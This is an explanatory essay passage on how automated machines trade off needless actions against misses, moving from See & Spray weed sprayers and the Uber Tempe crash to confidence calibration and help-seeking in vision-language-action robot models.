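Manufacturers publish much more about herbicide savings than about missed weeds. John Deere's *Getting Started with See & Spray Premium* advertises a reduction of more than 50% in herbicide volume. According to a footnote, the figure comes from the company's own strip trials in four states, which used the software current at the time and counted only non-residual herbicide. The page gives no hit rate for any setting or species. The best public figures on misses come from the university dye trials, which Deere helped to fund.

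Deere also offers an Application Savings Guarantee, under which customers pay only for ground the machine leaves unsprayed. A November 2025 John Deere news release summarizes it as "If See & Spray doesn't save you money, you don't pay." But another footnote defines savings as reduced application volume and excludes other costs, so herbicide not sprayed on a missed weed counts as a saving. Customers can also owe more than they save. If a herbicide costs $4 an acre, a farmer saves $4 on each unsprayed in-crop acre and owes Deere $5.

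The farmer can check the volume sprayed by comparing tank readings with the map of sprayed areas. On 1,000 acres of crop, a record showing 50% unsprayed produces a fee of $2,500, and if the true figure was 45%, the farmer has paid $250 too much. The comparison would reveal an error of that size, provided the nozzles deliver the right rate. A contractor's customer has to rely on the contractor's records unless the contract gives access to the raw files and tank readings.

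A guarantee could also cover misses, for example by setting a minimum hit rate of 90% on weeds marked by an independent tester. The simplest test would require the sprayer to hit 29 out of 29 marked weeds, which a machine with a 90% hit rate would do less than 5% of the time. But a machine with a 95% hit rate would fail this test more than three times in four. A test that rejects a 90% machine 95% of the time and passes a 95% machine 80% of the time needs about 180 marked weeds. Marking that many is too much work to do on every farm, but a manufacturer could pay for it on a few farms in each region after each major update and publish the results by species and setting.

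## What carries over to other robots that act on the world

Needless spraying by a spot sprayer costs little, and missed weeds seldom hurt anyone directly. Cars are a harder case, because needless braking can cause a rear-end crash and failing to brake can kill someone in front. General-purpose robots pose a different problem, since many produce no score that an engineer could compare with a threshold.

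### The one-second delay in Uber's test car

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's self-driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's lane.

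A test of detection alone would count this as a success with more than five seconds to spare. But the car failed to act, so errors in cars, as in sprayers, need to be defined by what the machine does.

Uber's software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman, but it didn't brake hard, and the car slowed only from 43 to 39 miles per hour before impact. Uber had built in "action suppression", a one-second pause in which the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The company told investigators it was concerned that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme maneuvers. The operator got no alert when the pause began and was looking down at the center console, where a phone was streaming a television show.

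After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it would only reduce the severity. But the car covered about 22 meters in those last 1.2 seconds, and it needed about 21 meters to stop at the deceleration that police judged possible on that road. Even if the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to engage, full braking from the start of those 1.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed to about 20 miles per hour.

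The pause was a form of the third option, a second look before acting. A lettuce hoe loses very little by taking a second look, but at 43 miles per hour the car traveled 19 meters during the pause, which was most of the distance left for braking. A car that needs to check a doubtful hazard should start slowing down while it checks.

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, because real emergencies are rare, but it was a mistake to rely on a person as the main safeguard. The operator spent 34% of the driving time looking down. NTSB calls this a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention in people who supervise a machine but seldom have to intervene. Alarm fatigue in crop inspectors is similar, though it comes from too many alarms, whereas the operator got almost none.

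Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these are best-case results. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during self-driving, kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and let its own system brake up to its set limits to reduce the severity of a collision.

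### Testing for needless braking

A US rule, FMVSS 127, requires automatic emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, on all new cars and other light vehicles. The text of the rule, *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* from the road safety agency NHTSA, includes tests for false activation as well as missed braking. Both are necessary because a car that braked for everything would pass any test of missed braking, just as a sprayer with every nozzle open would hit every weed.

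A few runs on a test track can't measure how often a car brakes needlessly in traffic. A car that did so once every 10,000 miles would almost certainly pass the test. Manufacturers can find such cases in driving records, because needless braking leaves a trace, as a needless spray does.

The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified the braking rule's requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the Department of Transportation reconsidered the rule. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), by the law firm Nelson Mullins, reports that the case was still on hold and that manufacturers still had until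 September 2029 to comply.

### Robots without a single threshold

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the wine bottle on the rack", into movements of a robot arm. A sprayer's software makes one yes-or-no decision about each patch of ground, whereas a vision-language-action model repeatedly chooses among a great many possible movements, several of which may be equally good.

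Some of these models build a movement from tokens, discrete choices that each have a probability. That probability applies to the next small movement, not to the success of the whole task. If there are two good ways to grasp a cup, a model may split its probability between them and give each a lower probability, even though either would work.

Many newer models use flow matching, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them step by step until they form a smooth movement. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out that these models don't naturally provide probabilities for their actions, so engineers have to construct a score instead.

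Large disagreements between versions of a model suggest that the training data didn't prepare it for the situation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) compares how several trained copies of a model would adjust the same half-formed movement. The resulting disagreement score detected failures with an accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) avoids training several copies by making small random changes to one model's weights and comparing the resulting movements.

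A threshold for disagreement has to come from recorded runs, because disagreement isn't a probability. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sets one from successful runs alone, so that no more than a chosen share of them trigger an alarm. This limits needless stops but not missed failures. Measuring missed failures requires failed runs too, much as checking a sprayer for missed weeds requires someone to mark the weeds first.

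### Does confidence match success?

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested token-based models on simulated household tasks, with 500 trials for each of 22 combinations of model and task set. They measured a model's confidence as the average probability of the chosen tokens before the first movement. The average gap between confidence and success ranged from 0.046 to 0.381.

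In the worst case, the model succeeded in 53% of trials. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between its confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.398. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 50% would have scored 0.25. Another model was poorly calibrated even though it succeeded in 97% of trials on one task set. Its calibration error was 0.162, most of which must have been underconfidence. A robot that used this model's confidence to decide when to ask for help would ask too often.

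Calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then leveled off or got worse. Late in a task, a model can be confident about its next movement even though the bottle has already fallen over. Zollo and Zemel therefore suggest letting a robot with low confidence continue while its gripper is far from any object, and stopping it if its confidence is still low just before contact. Likewise, the strawberry robot that rechecks ripeness after gripping a berry makes its final decision at the last moment when it can still back out. Zollo and Zemel illustrate their rule with a few simulated runs, including some in which it fails.

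Huang and colleagues tested a different score on a real robot arm. A small added network measures how closely the robot's situation resembles the same stage of successful demonstrations. They used runs with known outcomes to convert that measure into a probability of success. The last column of the table gives the Brier score for always guessing each task's success rate, calculated from their success counts.

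| Task | Successes | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.05 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.16 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The constant guess does slightly better on all three tasks. It benefits from hindsight, but these runs still provide little evidence that the score can distinguish runs that will fail from those that will succeed.

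The simulated results are stronger. Given one failed run and one successful run, the failed one got the riskier score about 88% of the time. A constant guess had a lower calibration error (0.017 against 0.062), even though it can't rank runs. A robot that has to decide when to ask for help therefore needs a score that varies with the risk as well as good calibration.

In 300 simulated runs, the robot succeeded 88.7% of the time without help. Briefly handing control to an expert in the riskiest 10% of runs raised this to 94.7%. That is 18 more successes for 30 handovers, so the help is worthwhile if a failure is at least 1.7 times as bad as a handover. Handing over 30% of runs raised the success rate to only 92.0%. Huang and colleagues chose which runs to hand over after scoring each one from start to finish, which a working robot can't do, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

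### Asking for help when several actions are plausible

A robot can also ask for help when an instruction is ambiguous. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a way to do this with conformal prediction, the method behind the earlier caps on missed fires and weeds. In their system, a language model plans the robot's next step:

1. The model proposes four possible steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "not listed here".
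2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. Engineers set a cutoff in advance from example situations in which they have labeled the correct option. They rank the probabilities that the model gave to the correct options, from highest to lowest. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, the cutoff is the 341st probability, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the cutoff. If only one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

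Suppose the cutoff is 0.20 and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, with two bowls on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, both are above the cutoff, so the robot asks which one to use. If the instruction specifies the plastic bowl and that option gets 0.90, the robot acts.

Like the earlier caps, the method doesn't need calibrated probabilities. If new situations come from the same conditions as the examples, the correct option reaches the cutoff at least 85% of the time, and poor probabilities only lead to more questions. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues rank each example by the lowest probability the model assigned to a correct step. Their method needed 10% to 24% less human help than the alternatives they tested.

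The guarantee of success assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the second assumption. Its robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and has a vision-language model compare descriptions of those results with the instruction. If several different results remain plausible, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm.

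Yuan and colleagues calibrated this system on 80 cases and tested it on 40, with a target of 85%. It met the target, but a result of 34 out of 40 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 94%. Asking questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, which is three more successes in 20 trials.

The system also needed less physical help. When the task was moving a cup, people intervened in 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever copies of its model disagreed. In a harder task, inserting a block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. Disagreement about how to move is therefore a poor reason to call for help if most of the proposed movements would work. These figures count a question as a single step, which favors the system that asks questions.

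Conformal prediction offers no such guarantee when conditions change. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease models, set a target of 90%. Four of the five models met it on patients from the same source as the calibration data, but all five fell below 25% on patients from another source. A robot calibrated in a laboratory kitchen could also act on wrong options far more often in someone's home. Its owner would need fresh examples from that home, and most households would find it hard to collect 400.

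### Where the comparison with farming fails

A sprayer makes millions of small, similar decisions, so people can count its errors and estimate their average cost. A household robot takes far fewer actions, and its failures range from a misplaced cup to a fire.

A household robot, like a tractor's obstacle detector, would need about 30,000 trials without a serious failure to show that its rate of such failures is below one in 10,000. At 20 tasks a day, that would take four years. A sprayer passes 30,000 weeds in about 35 hectares at the weed density in the Keiser trial's first year. Manufacturers could combine the records of many household robots, but homes differ, and a software update might change the robot before the trials were complete. Even measuring calibration on real robots is slow. Zollo and Zemel used only simulation because an equivalent physical study would take thousands of runs.

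Uber's test cars had traveled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the company's records list no earlier case of a car hitting a pedestrian while driving itself. That record was consistent with a true rate of up to one such collision in 17,000 trips. Staged tests with a dummy crossing away from a crosswalk could have revealed the problem much sooner.

A household robot's decisions also affect one another. If it grips a bottle badly, every later movement becomes harder, whereas missing a weed doesn't change how a sprayer treats the next one. The right place for a cup may also depend on who gave the instruction, which has no bearing on whether a plant is a weed.

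### Do cost thresholds suit only narrow machines?

A critic could argue that explicit cost thresholds suit only machines like sprayers, which have one action and two possible errors. A household robot with 50 tasks and five ways to fail at each would need 250 costs, many of them guesses, and its model might not provide a probability to compare with the resulting thresholds.

The reply is that the threshold can apply to the decision to continue without help, whatever the movement. If p is the probability of success, C the cost of a failure and R the cost of asking for help that prevents it, the robot should continue alone when

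p ≥ 1 − R / C

Suppose asking a person takes a dollar's worth of their time. For a cup that costs $5 to replace, the robot should continue without asking if its chance of success is at least 0.80. For a $100 vase, the threshold is 0.99. Setting these thresholds requires only a rough cost for each kind of failure. The robot's estimated chance of success can come from an added network like the one Huang and colleagues tested.

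That reply is convincing for the cup but much less so for the vase. Calibration errors on the real robot averaged about 0.10. If a score of 0.99 really means a 0.89 chance of success, continuing with the vase has an expected cost of $11, not $1. For a failure that costs $10,000, the threshold would be 0.9999, and no test of these models checks scores nearly that finely.

Preventing grave failures therefore requires limits that don't depend on the robot's confidence, such as a cap on the arm's speed and force near people. California similarly keeps workers out of the danger zone around driverless tractors. A household robot could use a confidence threshold of 0.80 for carrying cups but be barred from lighting a gas burner, however confident it is, unless someone is in the room.
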